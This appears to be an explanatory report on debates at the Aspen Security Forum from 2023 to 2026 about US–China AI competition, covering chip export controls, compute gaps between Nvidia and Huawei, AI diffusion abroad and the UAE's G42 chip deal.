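# The Aspen Security Forum's debates on US–China AI competition and export controls

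## The Forum, its speakers and the controls they argued about

The Aspen Security Forum is a conference on national security and foreign policy, held over four days each July in Aspen, Colorado. Its speakers are serving and former officials, company executives, academics and journalists. A shorter edition follows in Washington, usually in December. The Forum started in June 2010 with a narrower focus. Security Magazine's *Aspen Institute's Security Forum Set for June* (2010) announced a three-day meeting on homeland security and counterterrorism, run by the Aspen Institute's Homeland Security Program. The Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan body that William Perry, Brent Scowcroft and Joseph Nye founded in 1984, now hosts the Forum. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, chair the Group, and Anja Manuel is executive director of both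 the Group and the Forum.

In recent years, speakers at the Forum have often treated AI as a contest between the United States and China. Much of the argument concerns export controls, the government rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. Three positions recur, and many speakers hold more than one. Some want to deny China the advanced chips that AI needs. Others want to outpace China by building faster at home and selling American AI to the rest of the world. Still others want the United States to talk to China about AI's dangers.

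### How the Forum works

Most sessions are panels of two to four speakers moderated by a journalist. The rest are mainly "fireside chats", in which a moderator interviews one guest. Most slots in the Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) run from 20 to 50 minutes, which leaves little time for audience questions. At the July 2024 session on China, whose transcript the Forum published as *The China Challenge* (2024), the moderator promised about ten minutes of questions at the end.

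Attending in person requires an application and a pass, which costs $4,000, or $12,000 for a patron, excluding hotel and flights, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Participant Logistics Memo* (2026). The Forum's newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf* (2026), reported over 600 in-person attendees in July 2026, and its December 2025 issue reported over 250 at that month's Washington edition. Anyone can watch the July sessions online, live or afterwards. The summer meeting will move to Napa, California, in 2027 because Aspen's airport will close for six months of building work, and it will return to Aspen in 2028, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027* (2026).

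The Forum adopts no resolutions. According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *About Us*, the Group develops policy approaches in its own small gatherings, while the Forum engages the public. Debates at the Forum are therefore sets of statements by individuals, and there is no "Aspen position" on chips.

The panels also don't always include both sides. In July 2024 Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, shared the stage with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt praised the controls so warmly that Manuel joked about the department hiring him. The moderator, Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times, had to raise the chip industry's objection.

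### Ten sessions and who paid the speakers

The table lists the sessions most directly relevant to AI, China and the controls. It gives speakers' employers as the Forum printed them at the time. They come from the Forum's transcripts of *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023) and of the 2024 and December 2025 sessions called *The China Challenge*, and from its recaps of day three and the final day in 2025 and of days two and three in 2026.

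| Date | Session | Speakers and employers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | New Technologies and Old Treaties | Mark Esper (Red Cell, venture capital; former defense secretary); Bonnie Jenkins (State Department); Anja Manuel (Aspen Strategy Group) |
| 16 July 2024 | The China Challenge | Stephen Biegun (former deputy secretary of state; no employer listed); Alan Estevez (Commerce Department); Anja Manuel (Aspen Strategy Group); Eric Schmidt (Special Competitive Studies Project) |
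| 17 July 2025 | Cracking the Code: AI and National Security | Charlie Dent (Aspen Institute); Tarun Chhabra (Anthropic; Hoover Institution); Katrina Mulligan (OpenAI) |
| 18 July 2025 | Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era | David Petraeus (KKR, private equity); Anja Manuel (Aspen Strategy Group; Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel); Kent Walker (Google) |
| 18 July 2025 | Charting a Course in the Indo-Pacific | Nicholas Burns (Harvard); Kevin Rudd (Australian ambassador to the United States); Michael Green (United States Studies Centre) |
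| 10 December 2025, Washington | The China Challenge | Stephen Biegun (National Endowment for Democracy); Anja Manuel (Aspen Strategy Group); Michael Pillsbury (Heritage Foundation) |
| 15 July 2026 | The China Challenge | Nicholas Burns (Harvard); Tarun Chhabra (Anthropic; Hoover Institution); Elizabeth Economy (Hoover Institution); Robert Thomson (News Corp) |
| 15 July 2026 | Fireside Chat with Ambassador Jamieson Greer | Jamieson Greer (US Trade Representative) |
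| 16 July 2026 | What's Next: How AI Is Impacting Safety and National Security | David van Weel (Dutch minister of justice and security); Anne Neuberger (a16z, venture capital; Stanford); Robin Colwell (Intel); Amber Miller (Hewlett Foundation) |
| 16 July 2026 | Agents of Change: AI Diffusion, Digital Sovereignty, and Security | Timothy Haugh (The Haugh Way; former director of the National Security Agency); Talal Al Kaissi (G42 and its subsidiary Core42) |

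Several of these employers have a financial stake in the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and compete with Chinese developers who want the same chips. Controls hold those rivals back and may also leave more chips for American companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a press briefing from December 2025, the China scholar Rush Doshi pointed out that the same Taiwanese factories make chips for both countries, so each one sold to China is potentially one fewer for American buyers. Google stands to gain in the same way as a developer, but it also rents out computing power, and the newest controls apply to that business.

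Intel is on the other side, because it sells chips and loses revenue when it cannot ship them. In 2024, Sevastopulo put to Estevez the objection that lost Chinese sales leave American firms less to spend on research. He attributed it, with some uncertainty, to Pat Gelsinger of Intel, who had spoken on the same stage a year earlier. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, buys chips and benefits when Washington lets more American ones go to the Gulf. In line with that interest, its speaker argued that controls alone would not win the race.

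In these cases the argument and the interest match closely enough that a reader should know about both, though this doesn't make anyone's argument wrong. The Forum also receives money directly. Its 2026 event page lists Intel, Amazon and Microsoft among its "Premier Partners", and Anthropic and Google among its other supporters.

None of the ten sessions had a speaker from Nvidia, whose chips are the main target of the controls, or from any Chinese ministry, company or university. Manuel, by contrast, spoke on four of the panels and interviewed Greer.

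### The missing officials

The American government was thinly represented too, partly by its own choice. On Monday 14 July 2025, the day before that year's Forum opened, the Pentagon withdrew its speakers. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon withdraws senior military leaders from national security forum* counted about a dozen military leaders among them. Aspen Public Radio's *Pentagon pulls out of Aspen Security Forum* (2025) listed John Phelan, the Navy secretary, and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, among the scheduled speakers.

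The Pentagon's stated reason for withdrawing was political. A spokeswoman, Kingsley Wilson, accused the event of promoting "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president, and objected to its inviting former officials whom she blamed for chaos abroad. Her colleague Sean Parnell said the Forum's values did not align with the department's. The Forum replied that it would miss the Pentagon's speakers and that "our invitations remain open", as Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* reported. Adam Boehler, the president's envoy for hostages, still spoke three days later, so the boycott did not extend to the whole administration. But none of the three July 2025 sessions in the table had a serving American official on stage.

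The administration partly returned to the Forum. Andy Baker, the deputy national security advisor, spoke off the record in Washington in December 2025. The July 2026 agenda listed Greer, a member of the cabinet; Thomas Dans, who chairs the US Arctic Research Commission; and Robert Lighthizer, a former trade representative who now chairs the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, an advisory body. It listed no serving American military officer and no full-time Pentagon official. Phelan, whom a headline in the Forum's newsletter called the "ousted Navy Secretary", came a year late, after he had left office.

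The larger gap in the debate over chips is at the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the rules but has nobody in the table after Estevez in 2024. The people who have since loosened and rewritten his controls have not had to defend their choices in these sessions, apart from whatever Greer, whose field is trade, said about export controls in his interview. Instead, sympathetic outsiders such as Pillsbury, who had interviewed Trump for a book, explained the president's thinking on China.

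### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, so it scores a little under 16,000. BIS controls chips that score above a set threshold, with some further tests.

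Companies can freely sell chips below the threshold. Estevez told the Aspen audience in 2024 that the vast majority of American, Korean and Japanese chips go to China without a licence, and that the controls cover only a handful of high-end models suited to training AI. The Biden administration called this approach of strict controls on a short list of the most sensitive technologies "small yard, high fence".

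The seller of a chip above the threshold may need a licence, depending on where the chip is going and who will use it. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, the regulations also include a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

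Export controls also cover the machines that make chips, because denying China the chips would achieve little if it could make its own. Estevez called these controls "incredibly important" because China already has the engineers and the money. They depend on a chokepoint, meaning a product or machine that a rival needs and cannot soon replace. The best known is the equipment made by ASML, a Dutch company that Schmidt described on the same panel as a monopoly. Washington therefore needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and several makers of components. Estevez conceded that these countries fear Chinese retaliation and are probably right to think that America can absorb more of it than they can.

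A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, in a Malaysian data centre for example, and train a model on them without any chip entering China. This gives it compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, but for years the controls dealt mainly with hardware.

The rules have changed often, and not always in the same direction:

- 7 October 2022: Commerce announces broad controls on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers for China, which Estevez explained three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).
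- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands restrict their own chipmaking tools, and in October Commerce redraws the threshold to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under it.
- December 2024: Commerce tightens the controls again, a step that SEMICON Taiwan's *Silicon Security in the New Era of AI* counts among the main ones since 2022.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and new controls on some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
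- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- Mid-2025: It lets Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip.
- December 2025: It announces that it will approve sales of the much stronger H200 to China, for a 25 percent fee.
- July 2026: News coverage of the Forum refers to an American decision to raise the export status of the United Arab Emirates.
- 19 November 2026: A new BIS rule on remote access takes effect.

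The November rule targets rented access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H200s. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count together. Data centres that already provide such customers with more than that amount have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

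The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users there. It also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. The text is not final in every detail, since BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

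The rules change often, so the date of a session matters. In July 2024, Estevez was defending controls that his department kept tightening. The Washington panel of December 2025 met just after the H200 announcement, and the July 2026 speakers all appeared before the rule on remote access existed. The next Washington edition is due on 9 December 2026, less than three weeks after that rule took effect.

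## The case for denying China advanced chips

Eric Schmidt and Alan Estevez gave the Forum's fullest defence of the chip controls on 16 July 2024. Schmidt was not neutral, because he had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 report recommended limiting China's access to chips. The report also described China as America's peer in many uses of AI. Three years later, according to the Forum's transcript, Schmidt said America was "in much better shape than I expected" and gave the controls much of the credit.

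Their argument starts with the size of the computers. Advanced AI systems run on what Schmidt called huge supercomputers, and he said the gains come unpredictably as those machines grow. A developer that can't afford the next size up can't know in advance what it will miss. Growing the machine takes the best chips, because anyone with slower ones has to buy and link many more. Schmidt said in 2024 that the closest China could get to Nvidia's A100 was the A100s it already had, others it had stolen, and some inferior clones.

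China might respond by making its own chips, and Estevez said China was willing to hire people from TSMC for the experience it lacked. The controls on chipmaking machines are meant to prevent this, and Schmidt called finding the chokepoint at ASML the "genius" of the strategy. He thought most restrictions on China fail because China can work around them, just as Chinese phones replaced iPhones in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. He wanted controls only on things China cannot replicate, which he said excludes software and common chips.

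If every step in this argument holds, restricting a few chips and machines slows all AI development in China. Estevez could therefore defend a "small yard" of restricted technologies. His department's shorthand was "promote what we can, protect what we must". For example, he wanted Boeing to sell China 737 Max airliners but not the MQ-25, a military drone. He named advanced AI in China's military as the danger.

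Stephen Biegun said Chinese contacts accepted national security controls in principle, since China has its own, but feared that the yard of controlled technologies would keep growing. Estevez, on the same panel, gave them some reason for that fear when he said he was always asking what else needed protecting as China advanced.

### Huawei's phone and its AI chip

In 2023, Huawei launched a smartphone with an advanced chip while Estevez's boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The moderator, Demetri Sevastopulo, asked whether this meant China had got around the controls.

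Estevez replied that the chip was not as good as the one in Huawei's 2019 phone, and said, "I'll take that as a success." Huawei's AI chips concerned him more. He called the Ascend 910B a decent chip, not quite as good as an A100, and said Huawei was making it by "brute force", with state subsidies covering costs that a normal business could not afford. The controls were meant to slow Chinese progress while American companies kept advancing, and he never expected them to stop it.

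This aim is reasonable, but it's hard to tell when a policy has failed to meet it, because almost any Chinese chip that trails the best American one can count as a success. A fairer test would compare China's progress with what it would have achieved without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly.

### What a tenfold gap means

Schmidt said American chips were two to three times as powerful as those China could get. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips, due in volume in 2025, would raise that to five times, and another doubling would make it ten.

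Suppose that an American developer trains a model on 10,000 leading chips for 100 days, and that each chip, with its share of the server, draws one kilowatt. A Chinese developer with slower chips can match the run by using more of them or by waiting longer:

| American advantage per chip | Chinese chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power, at 1 kW per chip | Days needed with only 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
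| None | 10,000 | 10 MW | 100 |
| 2.5 times | 25,000 | 25 MW | 250 |
| 5 times | 50,000 | 50 MW | 500 |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 100 MW | 1,000 |

With chips ten times slower, waiting is hopeless because training would take 1,000 days, nearly three years, and the American developer will have trained several newer models by then. Buying more chips is possible but expensive, which is what Schmidt meant when he said China would need "an enormous amount of capital". The table's figures are rough. The power bill may be too high, since slower chips may draw less power than fast ones. The number of chips is too low, because linking 100,000 chips wastes more time on communication than linking 10,000.

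A similar gap appears at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that Horinger has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

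Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that measures compute in "H100-equivalents". The unit is a chip's peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. If its compute is 7 percent of Colossus 2's, matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency and prices would take about 2.4 gigawatts and $91 billion.

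China could probably find the power for its data centres, but getting enough chips to fill them is harder. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. The US lead is little more than two to one, far smaller than the gap between the two flagship sites.

### What Schmidt's ratio leaves out

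Schmidt compared single chips, but a country's compute also depends on how many it has, and by that measure China is further behind than his figures suggested. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply chip speed by the number produced and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, in clusters of up to 15,488. But it can't supply enough chips even for China, and it put off selling them abroad for that reason, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

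Software adds to the disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. They can still train on domestic chips at extra cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

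Comparing Huawei's chip production with Nvidia's also leaves out factors that favour China. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, and developers short of chips have every reason to look for such methods. Chinese companies have also obtained American chips despite the controls, by smuggling them in or renting them in data centres abroad.

Even large-scale smuggling of memory would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle, and Huawei is short of it. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This is because Nvidia gets more computing out of each gigabyte, an advantage Epoch AI expects to grow from nearly three times in 2026 to nine times in 2028.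 Smuggled or rented Nvidia chips weaken the case for export controls more than smuggled memory does, because they already have that advantage.

### Chhabra's version

Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at the National Security Council before becoming head of national security at Anthropic, presented the controls as part of a larger plan on stage in July 2025. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), he described three contests with China: who has the most advanced models, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who adopts AI fastest at home. He warned that America could win the first two and still face a "strategic surprise" if it lost the third.

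He said the competition "boils down to chips, talent, and energy", and that the United States should be "maxing out" all three. He said China had added around 400 gigawatts of electrical power in the previous year, and the United States around 56. That gap gives the United States a strong reason to protect its lead in chips. Chhabra listed export controls among the policies that could win support from both parties, though he thought the coalition behind them might differ from the old one on China.

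He did not explain on that panel how the controls would secure a lead, but his employer, Anthropic, has since done so in a policy paper summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic called compute the critical bottleneck and described two possible outcomes for 2028, in which either the United States locks in its lead or authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. It cited an analysis that puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's total compute in 2026, the same 25-to-one ratio that Somala and Bye give. The figure supports the claim that China is short of chips, but it doesn't show that the shortage will decide who sets the rules.

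Chhabra returned in July 2026 for a panel partly about the race to lead in AI. The forum's recap quoted only Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar at the Hoover Institution, who said that the Trump administration had dropped the political side of the competition with China but kept "a pretty fierce competitive spirit" in technology, economics and security. The South Korean newspaper The Chosun Daily quoted Chhabra and Nicholas Burns in a story whose headline, as listed in the forum's newsletter, described American officials as sounding the alarm about "Tech, Shipbuilding Gaps with Rapidly Advancing China". Schmidt had been less alarmed in 2024.

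The case for controls also depends on cooperation with allies. At a separate session on digital security, Burns urged the United States to compete over frontier technology together with its allies in NATO and Asia, according to Russia Matters' *Nicholas Burns at Aspen Security Forum* (2026). If the United States faces China or Russia one-on-one, he said, "then we lose leverage." This is true of chips, since the most important chipmaking machines are Dutch.

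### The forecasts and what happened

Schmidt said in 2024 that only Alibaba and ByteDance were doing significant training of large models in China, and that the start-ups were struggling. He was proved wrong six months later, when DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released a model that startled Washington. Charlie Dent, a former congressman, recalled in July 2025 that everybody was "taken aback". He said DeepSeek's technology might not be the best but might be good enough.

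Other Chinese models followed DeepSeek's. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues named GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the younger companies Z.ai and Moonshot, as the latest in a run of striking Chinese models with openly published weights. Schmidt was right that ByteDance would matter, and its chatbot, Doubao, now has 345 million monthly users. But he took the start-ups' troubles as a sign that China would not catch up, and some of them still came close to the frontier.

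By July 2025, speakers at Aspen had become less confident in America's lead. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), Anja Manuel predicted that "this is the year that the Chinese achieve parity with us", and said that China had perhaps 15 other exceptional models besides DeepSeek's. Kent Walker of Google called the race "neck and neck", then said that America's lead had shrunk from years to months and that China might be ahead in some areas.

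Later estimates fit Walker's "months" better than Manuel's claim of parity. Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, put the American lead at nine months in late November 2026, up from three to six months until recently. Lim Jong-in, a South Korean expert quoted in *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (Nam, 2026), estimated in November that China's models had reached about 90 percent of the American level. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' top models, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023.

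None of these numbers is very reliable. One is a commentator's estimate, another is a single expert's judgement, and the third comes second-hand from a leaderboard. They also measure different things, so the lead in months can be widening even if the gap in scores is narrow. All three suggest that China is slightly behind.

Which country leads also depends on the kind of AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in larger and more sophisticated agentic models, which carry out tasks in many steps, and China ahead in physical AI such as robots.

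### Has a lead in chips produced a lead in models?

America leads China in both chips and AI models, but its lead in models is far smaller. America's best site has about 14 times the compute of China's Horinger site, and Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, yet Chinese models trail American ones by months.

Part of the explanation is that compute brings diminishing returns. Developers typically have to multiply their compute to get each further improvement, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute is more than a tenth as good. The other part is that Chinese developers also used American technology. Parekh lists three sources that kept them close: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and the outputs of American models. A developer can train its own model to imitate those outputs, a practice called distillation, and benefit from a rival's training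 without paying for it.

This makes the record hard for either side to interpret. Critics can point out that China nearly caught up while the controls were in force. Supporters can answer that it did so partly by using American hardware and models, and that this is a reason to enforce the rules better. The controls have been leaky since 2022, so nobody has yet seen what tight ones would do.

In November 2026, according to Parekh, Washington and the American AI companies tightened restrictions on all three sources at once. The government's main step was the rule on remote access to chips. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that officials issued the rule the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, and that it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. These measures are too recent to explain a nine-month lead.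 If Schmidt and Estevez were right, the lead should grow over the next year or two. If it shrinks despite the new limits, that would be strong evidence against their argument.

Other American decisions could make that test harder to interpret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. By that estimate, Washington's licensing decisions would for some years affect the gap more than anything Huawei does.

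The controls may also have drawbacks that appear later. Brookings found that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry and to get more from less compute. Estevez accepted in 2024 that the controls were part of the reason China was trying to replace American products, but said that China wanted its own capacity regardless. Manuel cited a Chinese directive, nicknamed "Delete America", that tells state bodies and large companies to remove American technology. The controls have probably strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, though they did not create it.

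Companies need chips to run models for their users as well as to train them, and agents that work for hours use a great deal of compute. A country with good models and few chips can publish impressive results and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use them. Huawei's chip shortage at home suggests that China already has this problem, so the compute gap may matter more from now on than it did when developers competed mainly on test scores.

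### When Washington controlled the models themselves

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models. *Open or Closed*, from the National Committee on United States–China Relations, describes this as the first time Washington treated a frontier model, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. Washington had not enforced the Diffusion Rule's limits on model weights. The government later lifted the controls on Anthropic's models.

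Schmidt's own test counts against controls of this kind, because he had said that China can replicate software. At almost the same time as the June order, Z.ai and Moonshot released highly capable open models, which users abroad could adopt if they lost access to American ones. Restricting a closed model might still make distillation harder, but it also limits an American company's sales and leaves customers unsure whether they can depend on the product.

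Five weeks after the order targeting his employer, Chhabra sat on the Forum's China panel. Greer discussed export controls in his interview the same day. The Forum's recap of the two sessions does not mention the June controls.

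## The case for outrunning China and exporting American AI

Anja Manuel told the July 2024 China panel that to win a race, either "you hobble the other guy" or you run faster yourself. Estevez was working on the first, and she wanted more effort on the second. Stephen Biegun drew the same distinction in Washington in December 2025 and said the United States should concentrate on the part it can control. Manuel agreed, saying that hobbling an opponent achieves "not very much" in the end, but she still wanted to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China.

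Wessner (2026) similarly concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and that Washington should therefore pair narrow restrictions with steady investment in innovation.

### Money, power and people

Manuel's main example in 2024 was research funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 paid for new chip factories and authorised, by her figure, $175 billion for basic science. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and Congress had provided little of the $175 billion. According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, she said the National Science Foundation and its partners got "something like 19 billion" the year before, while China spent $50 billion on research and development.

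The American figures are about right. By most counts, the Act authorised $170 billion or a little more for science over five years, and $19 billion is roughly the combined budget of the three agencies it was meant to expand. It is less clear what the Chinese figure measures. It is close to the Chinese central government's science and technology budget for 2024, about 371 billion yuan, but total Chinese research spending is several times larger. The fair American comparison for a central government budget is all federal research and development spending, which is nearly $200 billion a year, about half of it for defence. Manuel was right that Congress had not kept its promise, but her comparison doesn't show that China's government outspends America's.

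In December 2025, she said that the National Science Foundation's budget "was cut by another 56%". The White House had proposed a cut of that size, but Congress rejected nearly all of it the next month.

Official figures broadly support Tarun Chhabra's numbers of 400 gigawatts of new power capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China's National Energy Administration reported about 430 gigawatts for 2024. The US Energy Information Administration counted 48.6 gigawatts from large plants, and rooftop solar may account for most of the difference from Chhabra's 56. More than four fifths of the Chinese additions were wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. That doesn't close the gap, because solar and batteries also dominated the American additions.

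China is short of chips, while the United States risks running short of electricity to power its own. Manuel described driving through a rural province in southern China and seeing whole mountains covered in solar panels, which she said powered Huawei and Tencent data centres. She credited the Trump administration with simplifying permits for new power plants.

The July 2025 panel had less to say about talent. An audience member pointed out that many top AI researchers are foreign-born, and asked whether changes to student visas and research grants were making the United States less attractive to them. Former congressman Charlie Dent said the damage was "already happening" and that university leaders had told him Europe was courting their best people. He wanted Congress to put more money into basic research. Chhabra answered with his line about "maxing out" chips, talent and energy, and Katrina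 Mulligan of OpenAI didn't answer. Nobody on the panel proposed changing visa policy, although that may be the cheapest way to speed up American AI development.

### How America could lead in models and still lose

Chhabra worried more about adoption, the use of AI at home, than about his other two contests, which were over the best models and their use abroad (diffusion). According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, he said armed forces gain little by handing out chatbots, and that the large gains come when a commander redesigns how a mission works around AI. He had seen adoption move quickly only where a commander insisted on it. Mulligan said AI still wasn't available at every Pentagon workstation.

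She also thought the public might hold the country back. She cited a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, which found that the percentage of people who trusted AI was in the 30s in the United States, Britain and other Western countries, and in the 70s in China and the developing world. She said America could win on the technology, but people would be "too scared to use it". A year later David van Weel, the Dutch justice minister, told the Forum that AI had become "one of the most hated technologies" before people had really used it. He blamed scaremongering and early regulation for his country's slow start.

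People use plenty of products they distrust, though. The panel's moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, had noticed far more people around her using AI in the previous six months.

The next day, Kent Walker of Google used history to make the same argument, saying the United States had often invented technologies, such as televisions and colour printers, and then let others deploy them better. He said 200,000 Chinese companies and some 600 million Chinese people were already using AI. Manuel added that every Chinese schoolchild would have AI lessons from that September, while the United States was taking "baby steps" by training a couple of hundred thousand teachers.

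Walker cited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies. Ding calls this diffusion, and Chhabra called it adoption. The book supports Walker's claim that invention isn't enough. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which is nearly the opposite of what the Aspen audience heard.

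Mulligan said that people in developing countries who build on Chinese open models will also build on the values in those models. She said that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, publish the values they train into their models. Chhabra wanted more financing for data centres abroad so that more countries would run American AI. After the brief June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR) saw a core tension in American strategy, because Washington wants American AI to spread but also wants to restrict the most advanced systems.

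### The UAE and G42

Talal Al Kaissi of G42 argued for exports from the buyer's side at Aspen in July 2026. He said a race takes both offence and defence, and "if you're only playing defense and export controls, you're not going to win". He used offence to mean diffusion, or selling AI abroad, with "the right safeguards and controls". Estevez had used a similar image in 2024, when he compared himself to a middle linebacker and the officials paying for American chip factories to quarterbacks, but he was describing investment at home rather than exports.

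Al Kaissi had just won most of what he was asking for. On 14 July, the Forum's opening day, the Commerce Department published a rule that moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5, the favoured export category that includes long-standing NATO allies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that Commerce previously had to approve every sale of advanced chips to the country. In November 2025 it authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, with strict security and reporting conditions. G42 had hoped for 100,000 a year, and by July it had received only a first batch. Under the new rule it can buy as many as it likes without those conditions, and the Emirates can also buy some military technology more easily.

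Supporters of such sales argue that the Gulf has cheap energy and capital, and that before the war with Iran it could connect a large data centre slightly faster than the United States could. Selling there also ties a wealthy state to American technology instead of Huawei's.

G42 had offered its own safeguards five months earlier. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that the company said it would use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a system to show American policymakers whether anyone was misusing its Emirati clusters. He called it a possible model for other companies. At an event described in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, Al Kaissi stressed that the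 control regime must be "verified".

The weakness of G42's scheme is that it is voluntary. Commerce can punish a company for breaking a licence condition, but the July rule removed the licences and their conditions, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access to chips in the Emirates. Just Security warned that this could let Chinese companies get around American controls through Gulf data centres, and that Washington would find it harder to protect model weights there. It also pointed to financial ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) raised G42's alleged history of passing technology to China, and noted that the head of BIS had called his enforcement staff too small.

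In return, Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China.

The November rule on remote access has since closed part of this gap, because having a large Chinese customer in Abu Dhabi now triggers the licence requirement again. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts, and the rule depends on sellers knowing who their final customers are. G42's tracking would help sellers identify them if it works as promised.

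Iran poses a different problem, as its drones and missiles have struck data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates. A Just Security article estimates that even with modest assumptions about delays and insurance, a data centre in the Emirates would now probably earn less than one in the United States. America may also have to defend the foreign data centres that the diffusion argument usually treats as a source of American influence.

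### Do controls starve American research?

Demetri Sevastopulo raised the chip industry's objection that losing sales in China leaves companies with less money for research. Estevez conceded that "we are definitely impacting revenue", but said that national security had to count for more because he was protecting "the long game", and that many of the companies he restricted were still doing quite well in China.

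Eric Schmidt went further and called the premise false. He said Nvidia had been the most valuable company in the world the week before. Manuel objected that the complaint really came from the makers of chipmaking equipment. Schmidt conceded the point, then argued that China was holding itself back by trying to build its own equipment industry.

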